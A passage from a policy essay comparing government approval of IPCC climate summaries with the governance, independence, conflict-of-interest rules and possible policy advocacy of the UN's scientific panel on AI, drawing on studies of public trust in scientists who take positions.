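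Edenhofer disagreed that policymakers had written their own summary. He told PIK, his research institute, that the summary was still firmly based on the science, although he would have liked more agreement on how well past climate policies had worked. Christopher Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's group on impacts, likewise called the approved texts "one-hundred percent consistent with the science". Both men may be right, but that doesn't answer Broome, who did not allege that the summary contained anything false, because a summary can be consistent with the science and still leave out important findings.

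The authors also disagreed about a remedy. In SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that insulating the summary further from governments would make it less relevant to policy. Governments merely accept the main report but approve the summary, and the three thought that approving it gave governments a sense of ownership worth preserving. They wanted scientists and officials to talk more and earlier.

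Victor doubted that this would have helped. He said that almost none of the reviewers' 38,000 comments on the drafts hinted at the fight over country data. A plausible reason is that governments gain by objecting on the last night rather than a year in advance, because the deadline then leaves the authors little time to find an answer. Victor wanted a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. He suggested that the public look to national assessments for difficult topics, though this is harder to do in Madagascar than in the United States.

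The best argument for approval is that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed word by word. In Berlin, the draft attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia wanted to lengthen the period and remove the words "fossil fuels". The final sentence attributes about 78 per cent of the growth from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and a similar share for the last decade of that period. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, had now approved that figure, so a small island state could hold it to the figure in a negotiation, which it could not have done with an independent paper.

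But approval binds governments less than this suggests. After winning the deletions, Saudi Arabia still recorded its "substantial disagreement" with the income groups in the main report, and India, Venezuela and Egypt supported its objection. Elections can also undo a government's commitment. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. A country that leaves gives up its veto, so the remaining governments may agree on some sentences more easily, but the IPCC will find it harder to claim that the world's largest economy supports them.

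### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also control a report by deciding when it appears. Since early 2024, they have failed at six sessions in a row to agree on a timetable for the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment. They disagree about whether all three should appear in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028 and is meant to guide new national targets and climate finance. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on October's meeting in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake.

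By the end of that meeting, delegates had reduced seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the remaining four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

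Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to the slower options. She points out that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so the fast options leave them unusually little time. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under any option only the physical science report would be ready by then. Under the first and fourth options, though, ministers would have all three reports by the summit.

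A slower timetable might help reviewers in countries with few climate scientists, but many of the countries its supporters say it would help don't want it. In 2025, most governments, including the least developed countries and small island states, preferred the faster schedule and thought dedicated efforts would do more for inclusion than delay would (Climate Analytics, 2025). A Pacific climate envoy called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries could keep holding up the reports.

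The argument has now spread to the budget, because governments reject budgets that seem to favour one timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the funds it already had. At an online session in the first days of December, governments agreed a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They put off the timetable again. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

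### Keeping governments out of the UN Panel

No government approves the text of either AI assessment, though this choice was contested for the UN Panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. He says countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

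This is one side's account, but it fits the history. In 1990 developing countries wanted to move the climate negotiations out of a body where Western experts predominated. In 2025 they wanted governments to have some control over a new body of experts. Both demands, though seemingly opposed, make sense for countries with many votes at the UN and few specialists. A country loses less influence over a body that is independent of governments if its own universities and companies supply much of the expertise. Northern governments also had a respectable reason for their position, since the IPCC had failed for more than a year to agree on a calendar.

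The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and, in Oweke's account, settled for a vague resolution to reach consensus. The resolution did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides these rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the appointment of the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States complained about how the UN had chosen the candidates and about authoritarian influence, and argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, its objection alone could have stopped the appointments. But the Assembly decided by majority, and the United States had one vote like every other country, despite having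 the most powerful AI industry.

Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because these compete for mandates and donors. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. Yet Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the secretariat is now in that office. They want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and the office, which has its own policy mandate.

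### Companies and the evidence

North and South both wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the Panel, but four of its 40 members hold their main posts at large American technology firms. Their inside knowledge is a good reason to include them, as it is for putting refrigeration engineers on the ozone technology panel. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they could have much more influence in a small drafting team, where two company employees among five authors would make up 40 per cent, or if the Panel needed everyone's consent to publish a finding.

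Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden complain that readers cannot tell which of these applies. The Panel's July report doesn't explain how members settle disagreements. It presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. The researchers want the Panel to publish its method, set out minority views and state how confident it is in its findings.

Tucker and colleagues also found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report, although the founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts. The Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, and such ties are hard for anyone in the field to avoid. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism,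 has also received money from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended a panel.

The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database, while the IPCC has a committee review its experts' forms in confidence. The Umeå researchers prefer public disclosure for the Panel, along with a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. This seems right, and it would cost little. Their proposal to publish records of the deliberations is riskier. In Berlin, delegates sent photographs of the draft to their capitals and took instructions by phone. Panel members might become just as cautious if their employers or governments could read who had said what. Summaries that leave out names would avoid much of this risk.

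Inequality between countries is prominent among the report's main findings, so the critics overstate their complaint that the report covers inequality and existing harms much less thoroughly than catastrophic risk. They suggest that the interests of the Panel's most prominent members may explain the difference. They have a better case when they ask how the Panel ranked its topics, since readers can only guess.

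Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they publish than through the panel members they employ. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about developers testing their own models, yet relies heavily on results from developers and people close to them to describe what AI can do, and does not explain how it corrects for this. If a company runs ten safety tests, its model fails four and it publishes only the other six, even a panel with complete editorial freedom will see only passes. Members' disclosure forms would not reveal the missing results, even if every member were honest.

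Saudi Arabia had less power than this over the income figures. It could strike them from the summary, but Victor and his colleagues published one of the deleted charts in *Science* three months later. Authors can't restore a test result that a developer never published. For AI, the fifth premise therefore holds fairly well against governments and poorly against companies. To strengthen it, governments would have to require developers to report all their safety tests, including the failures, or pay for independent tests.

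### A vote or a free hand for experts

A veto over the text gives a country with few AI researchers, such as Chad, the same formal power as China, but delegations need people and stamina to use it. The last session in Berlin ran from nine on Friday morning until half past seven on Saturday, with an hour and a half of meal breaks, and smaller groups had negotiated separate sections during the week. Broome heard that Saudi Arabia had sent ten or more delegates, who could take turns. A lone delegate can attend only one negotiation at a time, and eventually has to sleep or catch a flight. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that when governments approved the final summary of the sixth climate assessment in 2023, the countries hit hardest by climate change were no longer represented in the room by the end.

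The veto also lets every other country keep information out of a report. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States or China could have deleted the UN Panel's figures on each country's share of computing power, just as governments deleted the chart of emissions by region. A country with almost no computing power has little to hide in such figures and much to gain from their publication. It mainly needs research on how AI affects its own people, which a veto cannot provide.

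Experts whose wording no government can edit therefore protect most of these countries better, provided the countries have some say over who the experts are and what they study. Oweke's bloc was asking for roughly this. The Assembly's vote on members gives these countries part of it, although they could only accept or reject the Secretary-General's list. Countries without a national on the Panel have less assurance that anyone will notice when a finding doesn't fit their circumstances. They can share their views with the co-chairs twice a year, but the Panel doesn't have to answer.

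The footnote that the Netherlands proposed in Berlin could be a model for the UN Panel. IPCC rules let a country record an objection under the text. The Panel could let any government attach a short signed comment to a finding, with a reply from the experts, but give governments no power to delete text. Under such a rule, Saudi Arabia could have written that the income groups ignored a century of Western emissions, and readers could have judged that objection alongside the figures.

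## What neutrality gains and what it loses

Printing signed objections under a finding would show readers where governments disagree, but some defenders of neutrality would rather keep such disputes out of the report. They expect that the public will trust experts who don't take sides and that rival governments can start from the same text. Researchers have tested the first claim in experiments, while the evidence for the second is mostly historical and much weaker.

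### Trust in scientists who take a position

In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured how news of the endorsement affected trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a large sample of American adults about it and showed the other half a message about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

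Among Trump supporters, the news lowered trust that *Nature* is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to the 20th percentile. Trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. In the comparison group, 37 per cent of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

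The endorsement achieved little in return, since it did not noticeably change participants' opinions of the two candidates. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) similarly found, in a sample of 2,856 Americans, that an environmental scientist endorsing or joining a protest did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling.

Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who had been sure it would. Assessment bodies that promise neutrality create the same expectation, so the UN Panel would probably lose more trust than a campaign group if it endorsed a policy. But backing a candidate in a bitter election is very different from recommending a safety test, and Zhang measured reactions only once, so the loss of trust may have been temporary.

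Policy advice seems to harm scientists much less. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. They wrote six versions, ranging from a plain report of new evidence to a call for a specific policy. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that only a call for more nuclear power plants hurt Wilson's credibility. That loss was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

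With about 200 readers per version, chance alone could often produce differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss as small as the one Zhang found for scientists in general.

The same research group tested four topics on 2,453 American adults in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). Each participant read a newspaper article by Dr Wilson that gave information alone, with an uncontroversial proposal, or with a controversial one. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was to make yearly flu shots compulsory. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the information-only article.

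| Topic | Uncontroversial proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Chance could explain both marijuana figures, the gain from the hand-washing signs, and the tiny change for the controversial climate policy. The other four differences are clearer. Three are gains, and one, for compulsory flu shots, is a loss of about 0.27 standard deviations. In the Netherlands, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave almost 1,000 people a text about making gardens greener. Readers found its author more credible overall when the text advocated action than when it was neutral.

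Neutrality therefore seems to protect scientists mainly when the alternative is a partisan or divisive position. If so, the UN Panel's call for "legal incentives" to make AI systems safer would probably hurt its standing with the public very little, though a call to ban open models might hurt it more.

Scientists can also state their values without recommending anything. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues asked people to judge a scientist who said they cared about either public health or economic growth, and then concluded that BPA, a chemical used in plastics, was harmful or harmless. In the first experiment, trust fell in three of four groups when the conclusion matched the scientist's stated values, but in only one of four when it went against them. Participants probably suspected the scientist of reaching a convenient answer. The pattern was much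 weaker in a second experiment.

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. According to Scientific American, an earlier survey by Cologna of about 900 people in the United States and Germany found that most wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged. But people who support advocacy in general may still dislike a scientist who advocates something they oppose.

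The respondents in the 68 countries rated scientists lowest on openness, and only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. The gap between what respondents wanted scientists to work on and what they thought scientists do work on was widest for reducing poverty. An assessor who avoids distributive questions to keep the public's trust may therefore be making a mistake. However, people who favour hierarchy between social groups already trust scientists less, and Cologna and colleagues expect scientists who challenge unjust hierarchies to lose more of these people's trust. The survey was online and probably overrepresented educated people in several poorer countries.

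### Trust from governments

None of these experiments tested ministers or negotiators. A citizen who reads a Facebook post has little to judge it by except the scientist's tone and apparent politics. A government can have its own specialists read the chapters, and it has a good idea of how a finding would affect its interests. It might reject a scrupulously neutral report that hurts those interests, or accept an opinionated one that serves them.

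Kotcher's group also tested a single scientist speaking for himself, and Eos pointed out that readers might react differently to an institution. *Advocacy* (2025), an interview study of 47 climate scientists, adds that a scientist needs credibility with colleagues as well as with the public. Members of the UN Panel could keep the public's trust and still lose the respect of the researchers whose work they summarise.

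Governments seem to care at least as much about who takes part in an assessment as about its tone. India distrusted the early IPCC because Western scientists dominated it, and the United States objected to the UN Panel before the Panel had published anything, so more careful wording would not have prevented either dispute.

The best example of governments punishing an assessment for taking sides is an international assessment of agricultural knowledge that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. According to Velasco and colleagues, the experts advocated agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming, and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result. This is a warning to anyone who wants the AI bodies to recommend policies. But it is one case, and Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests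 and entrenched policies. Governments with those interests might have disliked the findings even without the advice.

### Evidence that assessments change decisions

A text that rivals share is worth more if it changes what they do. The usual example is the climate convention of 1992, which governments negotiated after the IPCC's first report. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC with making those negotiations possible. But Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, call the convention a measure of the IPCC's success while accepting that the IPCC "may not have been the main driver".

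It is hard to find out whether the report helped bring about the treaty, because there was only one convention and nobody can rerun the negotiations without the report. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the report raised the chance of a treaty from 60 to 80 per cent and that it left the chance at 60. Learning that governments agreed a treaty should raise this person's probability that the report mattered from 50 to only about 57 per cent (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.6), because a treaty was likely either way.

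Governments also commission assessments of problems they already worry about. Their concern could produce both the report and the treaty, which would make the report look more influential than it was. Negotiations can also influence assessments, as when the IPCC assessed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C after negotiators had adopted it.

The original Montreal Protocol was agreed before the ozone panels existed, so they can't explain it. Scientific American partly credits the treaty to scientists who publicly supported banning the chemicals. If that is right, advocates helped to win the agreement, and panels that are not allowed to recommend policy have helped governments carry it out. Defenders of neutrality should be fairly comfortable with this division of labour, but it suggests that neutral advice alone may not have been enough to secure the treaty.

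A shared text is easier to defend if its only purpose is to save negotiators from arguing about facts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that governments are not supposed to reopen an approved IPCC summary during climate talks. Hughes and colleagues explain that officials who comment on drafts also learn the science and can prepare a common position across ministries. Since the Paris Agreement, IPCC reports have also been a formal input to the global stocktake.

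These benefits are spread unevenly. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenary sessions, but only about 40 take an active part in decisions and in approving the text. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so active participation isn't limited to rich countries, but most governments still share a text that others negotiated.

Researchers could learn more from the UN Panel, because it reports every year. They could ask ministries about their plans on a topic before a report appears and again afterwards. If plans changed more on topics the Panel covered than on similar ones it left out, that would be better evidence of influence than a single treaty. Ministries might exaggerate, but researchers could check their answers against budgets and draft laws.

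### What neutrality can cost

One argument against neutrality is that leaving out who gains and who loses helps preserve the existing distribution. If a report gives officials a total but not how it is divided, they will tend to judge a policy by the total, and wealth and bargaining power will determine who bears the costs. Suppose a panel finds that a $2 million test would catch many dangerous AI models but doesn't discuss who could afford it, and a government makes the test compulsory. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 40 per cent and might close. The panel would have helped protect the large company from competition without intending to.

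The best defence of neutrality is that governments can discuss distribution elsewhere, and that experts who take it up may make things worse. IPCC economists took it up in 1995 and gave poorer people's lives a lower value. Leaving distribution out doesn't always favour the powerful, either, since the deletions in Berlin spared several developing countries an awkward comparison. These are good reasons for experts not to decide who should gain, but they don't justify leaving out who would gain. The panel in the example could have printed both percentages in one sentence.

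Critics also argue that hidden value judgements in a report are harder to challenge. A reader who believes a figure is neutral has no reason to ask what assumptions are behind it. The way an organisation works can also influence its reports. The government of each IPCC working group's developed-country co-chair pays for the group's support office, which has usually been at that co-chair's institution. Hughes and colleagues write that, as a result, these institutions' scientific visions and research networks have dominated the reports. The IPCC has begun to arrange more support for co-chairs from developing countries, but few ministers who read a summary would know the problem existed.

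By contrast, governments could question the ozone technology panel's deduction for foreign-owned factories because the panel had printed it.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that authors who aim for it make fewer value judgements, even if they never eliminate them. An author who thinks every sentence is political has less reason to remove a loaded word. Reviewers and outside critics also catch some of the remaining judgements, as campaigners did with the value of a life. This reply has some force, but it relies on someone with enough time and skill reading the draft, which nobody can count on for every assumption in an AI report.

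The third disadvantage affects countries that cannot do their own assessments. Hughes and colleagues report that some developing countries rely on IPCC reports to set national priorities and prepare for negotiations. As with the sea-level estimate of 2007, an omission from the summary therefore does more harm to Chad than to a country that can ask its own experts.

But a country like Chad may also have the most to lose if powerful governments abandon the shared text altogether. Suppose a report with detailed findings on who gains and loses is worth 100 to such a country if the major powers accept it, and 40 if they reject it. A more cautious report, which everyone accepts, is worth 60. The fuller report is the better bet if:

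100p + 40(1 − p) > 60

The condition holds when p, the probability that the major powers accept the fuller report, is above one third. A rich country with its own experts might value that report at 65 if others accept it but only 5 if they don't, because it mainly wants a text that others will respect. It would choose the fuller report only if p were above about 92 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two countries could reasonably disagree about how much caution is worthwhile, since even a rejected report can inform a government that has no other source.

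### Three remedies

Assessors could respond to these losses by disclosing their value judgements, reporting results under several ethical views, or giving up the claim to neutrality and producing an openly political assessment.

| Remedy | Time | Agreement needed | Effect on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose value judgements | Little, because authors know many of their assumptions | On what the authors assumed | Some readers may grow suspicious if the result fits the stated values |
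| Report several ethical views | More analysis and a longer text | On which views to include | Harder to accuse the authors of bias, but governments can quote only the result they like |
| Assess politics openly | Probably the most, because rival groups must answer one another | On who represents each worldview | More candid, but less useful as a common starting point |

Disclosure is the easiest option and should be routine. The suspicion in *Values in environmental research* arose when a scientist declared a personal commitment. An assessment body could instead state the assumption behind a figure and how a different assumption would change the result. In the methane example, authors could write that they compared gases over 100 years, and that over 20 years the farming country would become the larger polluter. Readers don't need to know the authors' personal views on farming. The experiments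 did not test this kind of disclosure, so it may also reduce trust somewhat, but readers can check it.

Reporting several ethical views takes more work than reporting one. Three views applied to ten findings produce 30 results, and most readers will not want them all. Authors could limit the exercise to findings where a different view would change which option looks best or who appears to lose most. In 1995, for example, governments explained in a few lines how different ways of valuing lives would change the estimate of climate damage. A minority view may still be left out if nobody has turned it into a calculation, so authors should ask for suggestions before choosing which views to include, just as they should when choosing which groups of people to compare.

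Castree and colleagues, who want openly political assessments, would go further and make room especially for worldviews that challenge one another's basic assumptions about power, valid argument and endless economic growth. They have a serious reason, because an assessment that stays within mainstream economics, as Beck and Oomen say the IPCC does, already rests on much of what its critics dispute.

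For AI, one group might argue for a pause in development, another for open models everywhere, and a third for treating AI like any other technology. Each would have to interpret the same evidence and reply to the others. A minister could learn a lot from such a report, including which disagreements more research might settle. But the groups would need comparable funding, or the one with the richest backers would write the most polished chapter. Governments would also have to support a report that included attacks on their policies, and the rejection of the agricultural assessment suggests that a few would not. Universities or foundations could try this more easily than the UN Panel. Governments would still need the Panel's reports as a common reference.

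### Proposals for the AI bodies

Velasco and colleagues want future panels to stay non-prescriptive but to use a wider range of evidence, including social science, local knowledge and private companies' experience. They write that scientific knowledge is "never neutral", so in their view a report can contain values even if it makes no recommendations. Wider evidence would help most with the third loss above. For example, a health worker in Eritrea may know how a chatbot fails in Tigrinya years before anyone publishes a study.

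This would take time, because assessors cannot judge a clinic's records or a company's internal tests the way they judge a journal article. Private evidence also comes from organisations that gain or lose from the conclusions, a problem Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Velasco's own position is relevant too, because she heads AI policy at the UN office that, according to Tucker and colleagues, now houses the Panel's secretariat. The brief states her job, so readers can take it into account.

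Bommasani, writing before the UN Panel existed, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should help researchers reach consensus on policy questions. He thinks the AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but should not also have to build agreement. He suggests starting with small trials: a permanent working group, a special category for papers, debates at the conference, and surveys before and after it. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, so it could reach far more researchers than a panel of 40.

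The conference also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers. Such rules can stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's work, but they would do less to counter an interest shared by thousands of researchers whose employers sell AI.

To avoid ideological disputes, Bommasani would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and how to decide which developers a law should cover. He would leave aside questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now. Researchers could probably agree on how reliable many tests are without discussing who benefits.

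The choice of which developers to cover is harder to separate from the question of who benefits. An executive order by President Biden required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A lower threshold would cover smaller companies and perhaps universities, while a much higher one would exempt almost everyone. Researchers can study how well computing power predicts danger, but they cannot tell from this how many harmless projects a government should burden to catch one dangerous model. If NeurIPS surveyed its members about the threshold, it could publish the full range of answers, with a list of the developers each threshold would cover.
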